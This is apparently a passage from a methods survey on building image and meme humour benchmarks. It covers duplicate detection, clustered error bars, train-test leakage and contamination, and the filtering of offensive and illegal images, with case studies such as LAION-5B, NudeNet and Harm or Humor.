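A computer can compare all 12.5 million pairs of hashes from 5,000 images in seconds. Comparing embeddings takes more computation, but modern hardware does it well. Larson and Leach compared 40,000 test documents with 320,000 training documents, or 12.8 billion pairs, in a single matrix multiplication.

Comparing every pair of images becomes impractical as a collection grows, because ten times as many images make a hundred times as many pairs. The MONET collection held more than 118 million images before the search for copies across sources, which would mean about 7 quadrillion comparisons. Aubin and colleagues instead used FAISS, a library for similarity search, to retrieve the 64 nearest neighbours of each image. Many similarity-search systems save more time by searching only the part of the collection most likely to contain a match, but they risk missing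 matches elsewhere.

The risk that an approximate search will miss a match seems small. *Dataset Collections* (2026) compares an approximate search with an exhaustive one on 3D medical images. The exhaustive search found a close match in another dataset for 5,552 images, and the approximate search found the same match for 5,539 of them (99.8%). Most of the 5,552 were easy, since 4,909 had a match with an identical hash. Even if all 13 misses were among the 643 harder images, the approximate search found 98% of those. A benchmark team doesn't need to take even this risk, because it can compare every pair.

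### Three collections in practice

In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (2021), Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues built HarMeme, a collection of COVID-19 memes mainly from Google Image Search and Instagram. They ran two free duplicate finders one after the other and kept the highest-resolution copy from each group. This removed 1,483 of the 5,027 memes (29.5%), leaving 3,544.

Such a high share is plausible for images from several overlapping searches. Copies also appear on different platforms. Matatov and colleagues found matches in two political Reddit forums for 20% of the 10,413 images they had taken from US congressional candidates' tweets. But Pramanick and colleagues don't report the settings of the two programs or any check of the 1,483 images they removed, so some of those may have been different jokes on the same template.

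For *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X. After removing exact copies, they computed embeddings with a network adapted to social-media images and compared every pair. They treated two images as near-duplicates if their Euclidean distance was 3.6 or lower, and kept one image from each cluster. About 71,000 memes remained after this step and another that removed images without readable text. They don't report how many near-duplicates they removed.

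The distance threshold of 3.6 is useful only with the network that produced the embeddings. Two embeddings of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so this network must use a different scale. If another team applied the threshold to embeddings of length 1, it would mark every pair of images in its collection as duplicates.

MONET shows how the methods work in sequence, although it is a training collection. Aubin and colleagues first removed repeated web addresses and pHash matches within each source, about 19.7 million images. Applying the same steps across sources removed another 1.94 million. SSCD, with a cut-off of 0.75, then removed 5.22 million more, leaving 111.5 million images. The address and pHash steps removed about four times as many images as SSCD, but they ran first, so we can't tell from these figures how many SSCD would have found alone. The cut-off came from SSCD's developers,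 who had measured 90% precision with it on DISC21. Aubin and colleagues confirmed it by looking at samples, but they don't estimate how many distinct images it removed by mistake.

A benchmark team can avoid relying on a cut-off by removing identical files, using a copy-detection network to find the three nearest neighbours of each remaining image, and having a person look at every pair. Three is a reasonable number to start with, because in the smaller test by Matatov and colleagues, going from three results to ten raised VGG-16's recall only from 92% to 94%. For 5,000 images, this gives at most 15,000 pairs, and checking them at two seconds each is about a day's work. If the team publishes its verdicts with the benchmark, others can restore images they think were wrongly removed.

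## Which copies should be removed, and how do duplicates distort scores?

Which images to remove from matched pairs depends on what the benchmark tests. If a model that explains one image correctly will almost certainly explain the other, the second is redundant and can be removed. If the model could get one right and the other wrong, the team should keep both and give them a shared group number, so that it can treat them as related later.

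### Hard cases

Cropping the signature off a comic doesn't change the joke, so a repost without the signature is normally a duplicate to remove. But if the benchmark tests whether models recognise an artist's style, the signature gives away the answer, so the cropped copy is the better one to keep.

A translated comic is a duplicate if the benchmark tests humour in general, but both versions are useful if it compares languages, because the drawing stays the same and only the words change. Such pairs would have helped explain why the models Wang and colleagues tested did better on English memes than on Chinese ones.

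Two jokes on one meme template are usually separate items. In "Is This a Pigeon?", a man mistakes a butterfly for something else, and people relabel the man and the butterfly. *A Template Is All You Meme* (Bates, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) shows two versions that use the same picture to make opposite points. In one, language researchers see ChatGPT as a source of data, and in the other, ChatGPT sees the researchers that way. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) labels the element that a meme shares with its relatives separately from the element that is new. A benchmark team could do the same and remove a meme only if both elements match those of another.

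People don't always agree on which memes belong to a template. Bates and colleagues asked two annotators to sort 50 pairs of memes and templates, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 1.0 for unaltered templates, 0.45 for customised ones and −0.11 for memes that mix templates or only allude to one. Annotators therefore need written examples of borderline cases.

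Two *Garfield* strips with the same layout are different jokes, even if a perceptual hash matches them. But a model that has learned the characters in training has an advantage on every strip in the series, so it helps to record the series or artist as a second, broader group.

### Near-duplicates that HumorDB keeps on purpose

A small edit can also be what an item is designed to test. *HumorDB* (Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman, 2024) is a benchmark built around such edits. One picture shows surgeons who seem to have cut a phone out of a patient's hand, and 83.3% of participants found it funny. In the edited version the phone is gone, and 85.7% found it not funny. GPT-4o, tested in 2024, called both versions funny, so its correct answer on the original is weak evidence that it understood the joke.

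The team collected pictures through Google searches, keeping at most 15 per search so that no style dominated, and made others with image generators. They removed offensive pictures and jokes that depended on text. Then they used Photoshop or an AI editing tool to remove or replace whatever made a picture funny. This produced 1,271 pairs of original and edited pictures in a set of 3,542 images.

With this design, a model could learn to detect editing instead of humour. Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman also made subtle changes to the funny originals, as they explain in *Is AI fun?*, an earlier version of the paper. They later tested five trained models on 650 unedited, unfunny photographs from other collections. A model that had only learned to associate editing with "not funny" should have called these funny, but the models called 62–81% of them not funny.

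Participants rated the original as funnier in 86.4% of the pairs. In the other 170 or so, the edit may not have removed the joke, or six to eight ratings per image may have been too few to show a difference. A team that wants a clean test could drop those pairs.

The pairs also show where the joke is. In the supplement to the *HumorDB* conference paper (2025), the researchers subtracted one image from the other to find the edited region, then checked whether image models attended to it. On average, the best model's attention covered only 27% of the region.

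Similar pairs exist for text. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) mentions pairs in which people edited a satirical piece from *The Onion* into a serious one.

If a benchmark pairs funny images with nearly identical unfunny versions, an automatic duplicate filter would probably delete one image from each pair, so a team should mark its pairs before running one. The team can also score the two images together, counting a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that calls everything funny scores zero.

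### Repeats inside the test set

If 30 of 1,000 images are copies of one comic, three percentage points of every model's score depend on a single joke. Repeats also make a score look more precise than it is, because the usual error bar is calculated as if each image were independent.

The YesBut benchmark by Nandy and colleagues has this problem even though its repeats are deliberate. Its 1,084 satirical images are versions of only 283 comics. Researchers still use it, and *SatireDecoder* (2025) calls it the only current dataset designed for satire comprehension without captions.

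Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance (the square of the standard error) of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

Here *m* is the average number of images per group, and *r* is the correlation between a model's scores on images in the same group. An *r* of 1 means the model gets either all versions of a comic right or none, while an *r* of 0 means its result on one version doesn't help predict its result on another. For YesBut, *m* is 1,084/283, or 3.83. Nandy and colleagues don't report *r*, but if it were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 2.83 × 0.5, or about 2.4. The 1,084 images would then give about as much information as 450 independent ones. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% margin of error would grow from ±2.9 to ±4.5 percentage points.

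Is 0.5 realistic? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for grouping on three text benchmarks. The last two columns of this table follow from his ratios and the formula above:

| Benchmark | What a group shares | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
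| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | A maths question in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

MGSM is the closest parallel to YesBut because it also repeats the same item in different forms. With MGSM's *r* of 0.28, the 1,084 images would be equivalent to about 600 independent ones, so 0.5 may be too high. But the formula assumes groups of equal size, and a YesBut comic can have one to nine satirical versions. If group sizes had a standard deviation of 2, an *r* of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of about 370 independent images.

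A team with results for every image doesn't have to guess *r*. It can compute the standard error directly:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})\Big)^{2}},$$

where *n* is the number of images, $s_{ic}$ is the score on image *i* in group *c*, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. Miller uses this form to compare two models, with *s* as the difference between their scores on an item. He also recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for this kind of analysis.

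A wider error bar doesn't correct the score, because a comic with nine versions still counts nine times as much as a comic with one. To fix this, a team can average the scores within each comic first and then average across comics. Suppose a model gets all nine versions of one comic right and the only version of another wrong. It scores 90% by image but 50% by comic. The second figure better measures how many jokes the model understands.

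This only works if the team has recorded which images belong together. Software may not be able to recover the groups later, because Nandy and colleagues report that the redrawn panels are "semantically distant" from the originals in CLIP embeddings. They infer this from a two-dimensional plot, which distorts distances, but a stick figure and a coloured drawing may well be far enough apart for a duplicate search to miss the match.

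### Leakage from a training part

Leakage means that a test image, or a near copy of it, is also in the training set. A model can then score well by memorizing the label.

The best-known measurements come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all taken from one larger collection scraped from the web. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) matched every test image with its most similar training image. One person then judged the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 in a row showed different content. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Including repeats within the test sets, duplicates affected 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's, and most were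 near-duplicates.

A classifier called ResNet-110 got 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong, but only 2.9% of the test images that had a duplicate in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six models rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same except that two models, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places.

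Memorising explains only part of this rise. ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.26% to 5.77% when new images replaced the duplicates, but deleting the duplicates without replacing them would have raised it only to about 5.4%. The new images must therefore have been harder than the remaining original ones. By the same calculation, memorising explains about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point rise on CIFAR-100.

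Leakage inflates accuracy by the share of test images that leaked multiplied by the difference in accuracy between those images and the rest. So the effect is small if few images leak, or if the model would have got most of them right anyway. This may be why *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from several test sets "barely" affected the results of models trained on large image collections.

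Leakage can even lower a score when a benchmark uses contrasting pairs. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one photograph from each pair in the NaturalBench benchmark. It scored 98.6% on those photographs but only 53.1% on the others, down from 65.9% before this training. The model had presumably memorised answers that were wrong for the matching photographs. Jain and colleagues avoid this by keeping both halves of a pair in the same part of HumorDB.

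### Splitting by cluster or artist

The general remedy is to assign whole groups of images to the training or test set. A team gives every image a group number, treating each ungrouped image as a group of one. It then shuffles the groups and assigns each to one set. A benchmark without a training set also needs group numbers, because other researchers may train on some of its items or use them as worked examples in a prompt.

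Bates and colleagues split existing meme datasets so that no template appeared in both training and test. To do this, they collected 5,220 templates and 49,531 examples from Know Your Meme, a website where users document memes, and matched memes from the datasets to the nearest template. A meme too far from any template became its own group.

If models had relied on remembering templates, splitting the memes by template should have lowered their scores. With the most lenient definition of a template and the largest model, scores fell from 63.6 to 59.3 on MultiOff, a set of 743 political memes, but rose from 71.8 to 86.3 on MAMI, a much larger set of memes labelled for misogyny. However, splitting by template also changed which memes were in the test sets, so the new MAMI test may have been easier. A random split of the same memes would have been a better comparison than the original split.

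Bates and colleagues acknowledge the argument that each template should appear in both the training and test sets because a model can't interpret a template it has never seen. But they prefer to test on memes that are as new as possible. Both approaches are reasonable. Sharing templates tests whether a model can understand a new joke in a familiar format, while separating them tests whether it can cope with an unfamiliar one.

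Splitting by artist is even stricter, because it also keeps an artist's characters, drawing style and favourite subjects from appearing in both the training and test sets. This is impossible when one artist drew the whole collection, as with the 283 original YesBut comics. PixelHumor has seven series, so a team could train on six and test on the seventh, repeating this for each series. The average score would be quite uncertain because it would come from only seven groups.

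### Contamination from the open web

Splitting a benchmark carefully doesn't help if the tested model has already seen its comics elsewhere. Even if a team deletes every repeated *Garfield* strip from its collection, the strips it keeps will still be all over the web. Whether the model has also seen an explanation probably matters most, and Know Your Meme explains thousands of meme templates. Some of this knowledge is legitimate, since nobody can understand a meme about Zhuge Liang without knowing who he was. It becomes a problem when the model reproduces an explanation it couldn't have worked out.

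To study contamination, Park and colleagues deliberately trained two models with downloadable weights, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the test questions of two image benchmarks for one to three passes. They then used an image generator to alter each picture so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. They discarded questions whose altered pictures no longer had a clear answer, which left 440 of 765 questions in one benchmark and about a third of 1,500 in the other.

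On the second benchmark, MMStar, the original Qwen2-VL scored 62.0% on the real pictures and 78.2% on the altered ones, which were often easier to read. One version trained for three passes on the test questions scored 99.0% on the real pictures and 56.0% on the altered ones, a 43-point drop that is a clear sign of memorising.

The effect is less clear in a more realistic test, in which the team mixed one benchmark into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained LLaVA on it once. The model scored 51.8% on the real pictures, no higher than the clean model's 52.1%. On the altered pictures it scored 50.0%, or eight fewer correct answers out of 440 than on the real ones, which could be chance. A single exposure may therefore do little harm, but a famous comic can appear in training data many times.

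In an older study, *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) also planted test questions in training data. When they added 1,340 questions from ScienceQA, a science benchmark, the model's score rose from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%. To look for contamination in existing models, they shuffled the answer options and checked whether scores fell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2.4 points on the ScienceQA test questions and 5.3 on the training questions. Park and colleagues later found that shuffling options does not reliably detect contamination, so the experiment with planted questions is the stronger evidence.

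GPT-4o did 10% better on HumorDB when Jain and colleagues left out the edited images, which made them suspect contamination. The improvement could also come from a mild tendency to label images funny, because about 350 of the remaining 400 or so test images are funny. A model that labelled every image funny would go from 50% to about 87% accuracy without having seen any of them before.

The method used by Park and colleagues could give better evidence for comics. In Gudim's comic about the driver who stops for ducks, a team could change the Peking duck restaurant into a pizzeria. A model that still explained the joke about eating duck would be repeating a memorized explanation. The edit has to be done carefully, and the team has to check that people no longer see the original joke.

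New material is another defence. Wang and colleagues collected their memes between June and December 2025, so a model whose training data ended earlier can't have seen their reference explanations. It may still have seen the memes, because a meme can be made long before a team collects it.

### The cost of removing too much

A broad definition of "duplicate" can remove far more images than a strict one. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) discusses copies of CIFAR test images in the parent collection of 80 million pictures. Under one earlier definition, nearly 14 million of these counted as near-duplicates of 10,000 test images. A stricter check removed about 24,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100.

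Keeping only one example of each meme template would remove the most examples from the most popular templates. In the collection by Bates and colleagues, it would discard at least 89% of the examples. The remaining test would cover many rare formats but include almost nothing on how people adapt a common one. Similarly, if a team tried to avoid contamination by dropping every comic it could find elsewhere online, it would lose the most reposted artists and test models mainly on obscure work.

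A cap is often better than a ban. HumorDB, for example, limits each search to 15 images, and a team could set similar limits per template and per artist. It can then report how concentrated the collection is. Wang and colleagues do this for the characters, works and other cultural references in MemeBench. Of the 2,072 references, 86.9% appear in only one meme, and the most common appears in 1.3% of the memes.

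A developer whose model will explain memes to the public may want common memes to count for more in the score, because users will ask about them more often. If the team keeps one copy of each image and records how many copies it found, it can publish one score that counts every joke equally and another weighted by the number of copies. The number of copies also depends on where the team searched, so the weighted score is only a rough guide to what people see.

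## How is offensive material filtered, and what does filtering change?

After removing unwanted copies, a team has to check what the remaining images show. A few may be illegal to possess. Many more may be lawful but cruel, sexual or racist, and a benchmark for dark humour needs some of these.

### Illegal images and offensive ones

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the most clearly illegal category. In the US, even accidental viewing or possession is a federal crime, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), and most institutions are not allowed to look at a suspected image to check it. There are a few exceptions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has an agreement with prosecutors. Canadian law makes some allowance for research, and two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility.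 A benchmark team should assume that no exception covers it.

UK law also prohibits some cartoons, manga and other drawings, under a different statute from the one covering photographs, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains. The law treats AI-generated images as photographs if they look real enough, according to the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

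The law on intimate pictures published without consent varies more between countries. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported voyeuristic photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. They could easily identify some of the women by reverse image search. Such pictures serve no purpose in a humour benchmark, so they can be left out whatever the local law is.

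Most other offensive material is lawful in most countries, so whether to keep it depends on what the benchmark tests. A team should therefore filter for illegal and offensive images separately. A filter strict enough to catch illegal images would delete many usable jokes if the team also used it for offensive ones.

### The layers of a filter

Filtering starts with the choice of sources. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, one of the two Purdue researchers, told 404 Media that she doesn't scrape adult Reddit forums for her work on identifying hands, because she can't verify the age of the people who post there. Few humour benchmarks need such forums. The seven published series in PixelHumor carry much less risk than an anonymous image board, though a benchmark built from them leaves out humour found only on image boards.

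The next layer compares the images with lists of known CSAM. Organisations such as the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) share hashes of these images, so a team can check for them without having a copy. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends using a tool such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which uses perceptual hashing, or working with a child-safety organisation. The check finds only images that are already on a list, and it should come before anyone opens the collection.

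Classifiers for nudity or violence can flag images that aren't on any list. They typically give each image a score from 0 to 1, and the team chooses a cut-off. A classifier trained on photographs may do badly on line drawings, so the team needs to test it on a sample of its own comics.

Software can also read the text in an image and check it with a keyword list or a text classifier, but words alone can mislead. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful and harmless jokes, includes one that compares a wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. No single word in it is offensive. The benchmark also includes a pun about what fat computers eat (megabytes), which its annotators considered harmless but GPT-5.2 flagged as body shaming.

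A vision-language model can judge the picture and the words together, which helps with memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but offensive in combination. The result depends on how the prompt defines "offensive", so the team should publish the prompt. It should also run the hash check first, because using a commercial model means sending the images to its provider.

Human review comes last. As with duplicates, reviewers need written examples of borderline cases.

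### Why most flagged images are acceptable

Suppose a team has collected 10,000 images, of which 100 violate its rules. Its filter catches 90% of the violating images (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 violating images and 495 acceptable ones, so its precision, the share of flagged images that violate the rules, is only about 15%. The other ten violating images remain among the 9,415 that it didn't flag.

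The precision is low because acceptable images outnumber violating ones 99 to 1. If the team deleted everything the filter flagged, it would lose 495 acceptable images to remove 90 violating ones. At ten seconds per image, a person could review all 585 in just over an hour and a half and restore most of the 495.

Finding the ten missed images takes longer, because looking through all 9,415 at the same pace would take about 26 hours. Checking only a sample doesn't help much, since a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of the ten about a third of the time. But people have to look at every image in a benchmark anyway to annotate it, so the annotators act as the last filter. They need a warning that the earlier filters miss some offensive images, and an easy way to report any they find.

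If a second filter had the same recall and false-positive rate as the first but made unrelated mistakes, the two together would miss only one violating image, although they would flag about 965 acceptable ones. In practice, both are likely to miss the same subtle jokes, so the improvement would be smaller.

Amazon's 2025 figures show how low a filter's precision can be. The company scanned public web data for known CSAM before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 images and videos. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of them, or 0.4%. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

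Amazon had already reported all the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US reporting centre, and later had to retract more than a million of them. A benchmark team will have far fewer matches, but it usually can't check them itself, so if it sets a loose threshold, a hotline has to check them.

### Tiny Images

Tiny Images was a collection of 79.3 million pictures that researchers at MIT and New York University scraped from search engines in the 2000s. They used nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, as search terms and kept them as labels. WordNet contains slurs, so some of the labels were slurs. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a racist slur and others with terms such as "child molester".

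Prabhu and Birhane drew attention to this in 2020, and the creators withdrew the dataset, apologised and asked people to delete their copies. In a letter reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the creators explained that they didn't try to clean the dataset because each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels, so people might not recognise the offensive ones even if they could look at every picture.

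A benchmark of a few thousand full-size comics doesn't have this problem, but its labels can still be offensive. A team that uses a slur to search for memes and then saves it as a topic label repeats the mistake. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that social norms change, so even careful labels need rechecking from time to time.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the same images and labels from other datasets that share its source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn from Tiny Images and remained in use after it was withdrawn. ImageNet, like Tiny Images, used WordNet for its labels. Its curators judged 1,593 of its categories of people impossible to recognise from a picture, and Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of these in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent.

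### LAION-5B and its cleaned version

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images, published by the non-profit LAION for training AI models. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse images without viewing them. He submitted links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe to PhotoDNA, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) verified the matches. He then used embeddings to look for similar images near the confirmed ones. In one segment of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 search results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

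Thiel reported 3,226 suspected images in total, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. He called the result a significant undercount because hash lists are incomplete, many images had already disappeared, and the classifier that selected the links made mistakes.

LAION took the dataset down, then released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared hashes it had computed in early 2023 with about 16 million hashes of known images and links from the IWF and C3P, and with further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's study had validated, without anyone at LAION having to open them.

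LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That bound is reasonable for files on the lists. But LAION's cryptographic hashes would have missed recompressed copies, and the lists don't include images that the organisations haven't found yet, so the original dataset could have contained more than 2,236 abuse images.

LAION also removed about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 on its unsafe-content classifier and contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version uses a cut-off of 0.45 and leaves out about 176 million. LAION says it chose 0.95 because that was the lowest score of any match, yet its own log records 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95. If the log is right, only the hashes would have caught those samples.

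The 65 million entries removed are only about 1% of a training collection this large. In a 1,000-image benchmark, 1% is ten images, but if all ten are sexual or violent jokes, removing them may eliminate most of the benchmark's material on those subjects.

### NudeNet

The datasets used to train filtering tools can contain the same kind of material the tools are meant to remove. NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 images in it that were known or suspected child sexual abuse material or other harmful material involving minors (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims.

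C3P used image matching and manual review but did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about, so this count may also be too low. It still amounts to about one image in a thousand. The dataset's sources included adult websites as well as social media, which supports treating the choice of sources as the first step in filtering.

The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. In a review of 50 of these, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. A team that uses only the classifier doesn't receive the images, but it still relies on a tool trained on pictures of abuse. Teams should at least ask what data any nudity detector they use was trained on.

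### What to do on finding an illegal image

A team that suspects an image is CSAM should stop processing the collection and restrict access to it. Nobody should open the file again, forward it to a colleague or submit it to a commercial model to check it. The team should note the image's web address, or its hash if the software has already computed one, and contact its institution's lawyers and a hotline such as NCMEC, C3P or the IWF. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory took a similar approach, reporting addresses to NCMEC and C3P and letting C3P view the images.

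US law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM once they know of it. A research group may not count as a provider, and 404 Media found it unclear how the law treats a dataset that contains only links. The lawyers should answer these questions and explain when and how to delete the file, including any backups.

Uploading unchecked images to ordinary cloud storage is risky. Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded the NudeNet dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Google suspended his accounts. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he couldn't get into them for months, and that his complaint to a child-safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal.

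Quietly removing illegal images from a public benchmark can make things worse, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see which entries are missing, and those entries point to the images. To prevent this, LAION removed such entries along with tens of millions of others. A small benchmark doesn't have enough entries to do the same, so the team should take the old version offline before releasing a new one and ask the hotline how to word the notice.

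A dataset also needs a contact address that somebody reads. A user reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face in August 2022, and an engineer replied in March 2023.

### What removal takes away

None of this applies to lawful but offensive images. The usual arguments for removing them are that they distress annotators, hurt the people they mock and may spread further through the benchmark. These harms are real, and many tests, such as putting comic panels in order, work just as well without offensive images.

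Removal is harder to justify when the benchmark is meant to measure humour in general. The 5% false-positive rate in the example above is an average, and the mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 acceptable images are dark jokes, and the filter flags 200 of them, along with 295 of the other 9,400. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but the collection loses 40% of its acceptable dark jokes and only about 3% of the other acceptable images.

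A filter's error rate can also differ between languages. Sharshar and colleagues tested ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, on written jokes. It flagged more than 90% of the harmful Arabic jokes, but its overall accuracy was only 55.8%. These figures and the label counts imply that it also flagged about 76% of the harmless Arabic jokes, compared with 44% of the harmless English ones. A team using it as an automatic filter would discard most of its harmless Arabic jokes.

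Other models don't show the same pattern. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 flagged harmless written jokes more often in Arabic (about 12%) than in English (8%), but harmless memes more often in English (14%) than in Arabic (8%). The Arabic and English jokes were also different, so language may not be the only cause. A fairer test would use translations of the same jokes.

Filtering can also remove speech by minorities. A keyword filter treats a slur the same way whether it appears in an attack or in a comic where a member of the targeted group mocks the people who use it. A broad rule applied by human annotators can have the same effect. The annotation guideline in *Harm or Humor* counts a joke as harmful if it includes sexual, violent, racial, disability-related, religious or historical themes "capable of causing discomfort". A wheelchair user's comic about a building with no ramp could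 meet that definition.

A team can measure such losses in its own collection by recording each image's language, source and topic before filtering, listing the images the filter flags, and having people judge a sample of them. If the filter removes a much larger share of acceptable images from one language, source or topic than from another, that group needs a different threshold or more human review.

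Filtering can also remove most of a subject. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that ImageNet's curators proposed dropping 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people. They had good reasons, since many of the labels were offensive or described something a photograph can't show. But a test built on the remaining 158 categories would cover a much narrower range of descriptions of people, and its users would need to know that.

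### Labelling dark comics in PixelHumor

A team can label potentially offensive comics instead of removing them. Ryan and colleagues warn that series such as *Cyanide and Happiness* may contain violence, sexual content and dark humour. They keep these comics because they are useful for studying dark humour and hate speech, but plan to separate them from the rest and label them "potentially harmful".

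This lets a school or company leave them out while a safety researcher uses them. It also allows separate scores, which can reveal a weakness that hardly affects the average. Suppose a model gets 40% of the dark comics right and 62% of the others. If 5% of the comics are dark, as the paper estimates, its overall score is 60.9%. Removing the dark comics raises it by only 1.1 points.

A score for the dark comics would be imprecise, though, because 5% of 2,800 is only 140 comics. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error would be about ±8 percentage points. It is also unclear from the paper whether the label applies to individual comics or to a whole series. If it applies to all of *Cyanide and Happiness*, leaving out the labelled comics would also remove that publisher's harmless jokes.

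### Keeping harmful jokes on purpose

*Harm or Humor* deliberately collects harmful jokes to test whether models recognise them. The dataset has 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 images and 1,202 videos. Seven annotators labelled every item as safe or harmful, and sorted the harmful ones into explicit, where the offence is obvious, and implicit, where it has to be inferred. A majority vote decided each label, without discussion among the annotators. Of the images, 3,057 are safe, 1,835 implicitly harmful and 1,113 explicitly harmful.

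An automatic filter would have removed many of the explicit images and fewer of the implicit ones, so a filtered collection couldn't show how differently models handle the two. Each cell in the table gives the English figure, then the Arabic one. The last column is calculated from the published scores and label counts.

| Model | Accuracy on images (%) | Implicit harm caught (%) | Explicit harm caught (%) | Safe images flagged (%) |
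|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 / 60.6 | 49.7 / 42.0 | 88.5 / 47.4 | 14 / 8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 / 61.8 | 45.1 / 42.0 | 80.5 / 46.8 | 12 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 / 70.2 | 33.7 / 41.9 | 81.2 / 68.7 | 8 / 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.1 / 56.4 | 10.5 / 23.3 | 61.3 / 43.7 | 2 / under 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.7 / 52.8 | 36.1 / 33.5 | 70.1 / 31.9 | 9 / 7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 61.8 / 33.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0 |

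Accuracy is a poor measure of how well these models detect harmful images. LLaVA-NeXT caught none, and its accuracy scores of 61.8% and 33.5% are the shares of safe images in the two languages. In Arabic, labeling every image harmful would score 66.5%, higher than every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The columns for harm caught are more useful. GPT-5.2 found most of the explicit harm in English but only half of the implicit harm. Sharshar and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface signs such as visible weapons, and that weaker models often fail to read Arabic memes. They warn that using one threshold for both languages would let more harmful Arabic content through.

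The team notes that the Arabic set is smaller than the English one, but not that the sources differ, which also weakens the comparison between languages. Of the 3,701 English images, 3,550 come from D-HUMOR, an existing collection of dark-humour memes from Reddit. The Arabic images come from Reddit and Wikimedia Commons. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect the kind of meme rather than the language.

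Another problem is that the paper defines harm in three different ways. In one place, it says that a harmful joke uses a sensitive theme to demean or target someone. The annotation guideline is broader and requires only a sensitive theme that could cause discomfort. The prompt for images includes "inappropriate words or visuals" in its definition. In one written example, GPT-5.2 recognised a mild sexual pun but called it harmless because it demeaned nobody, whereas the annotators had labelled it harmful. The model's answer fits the paper's narrower definition but not the annotation guideline.

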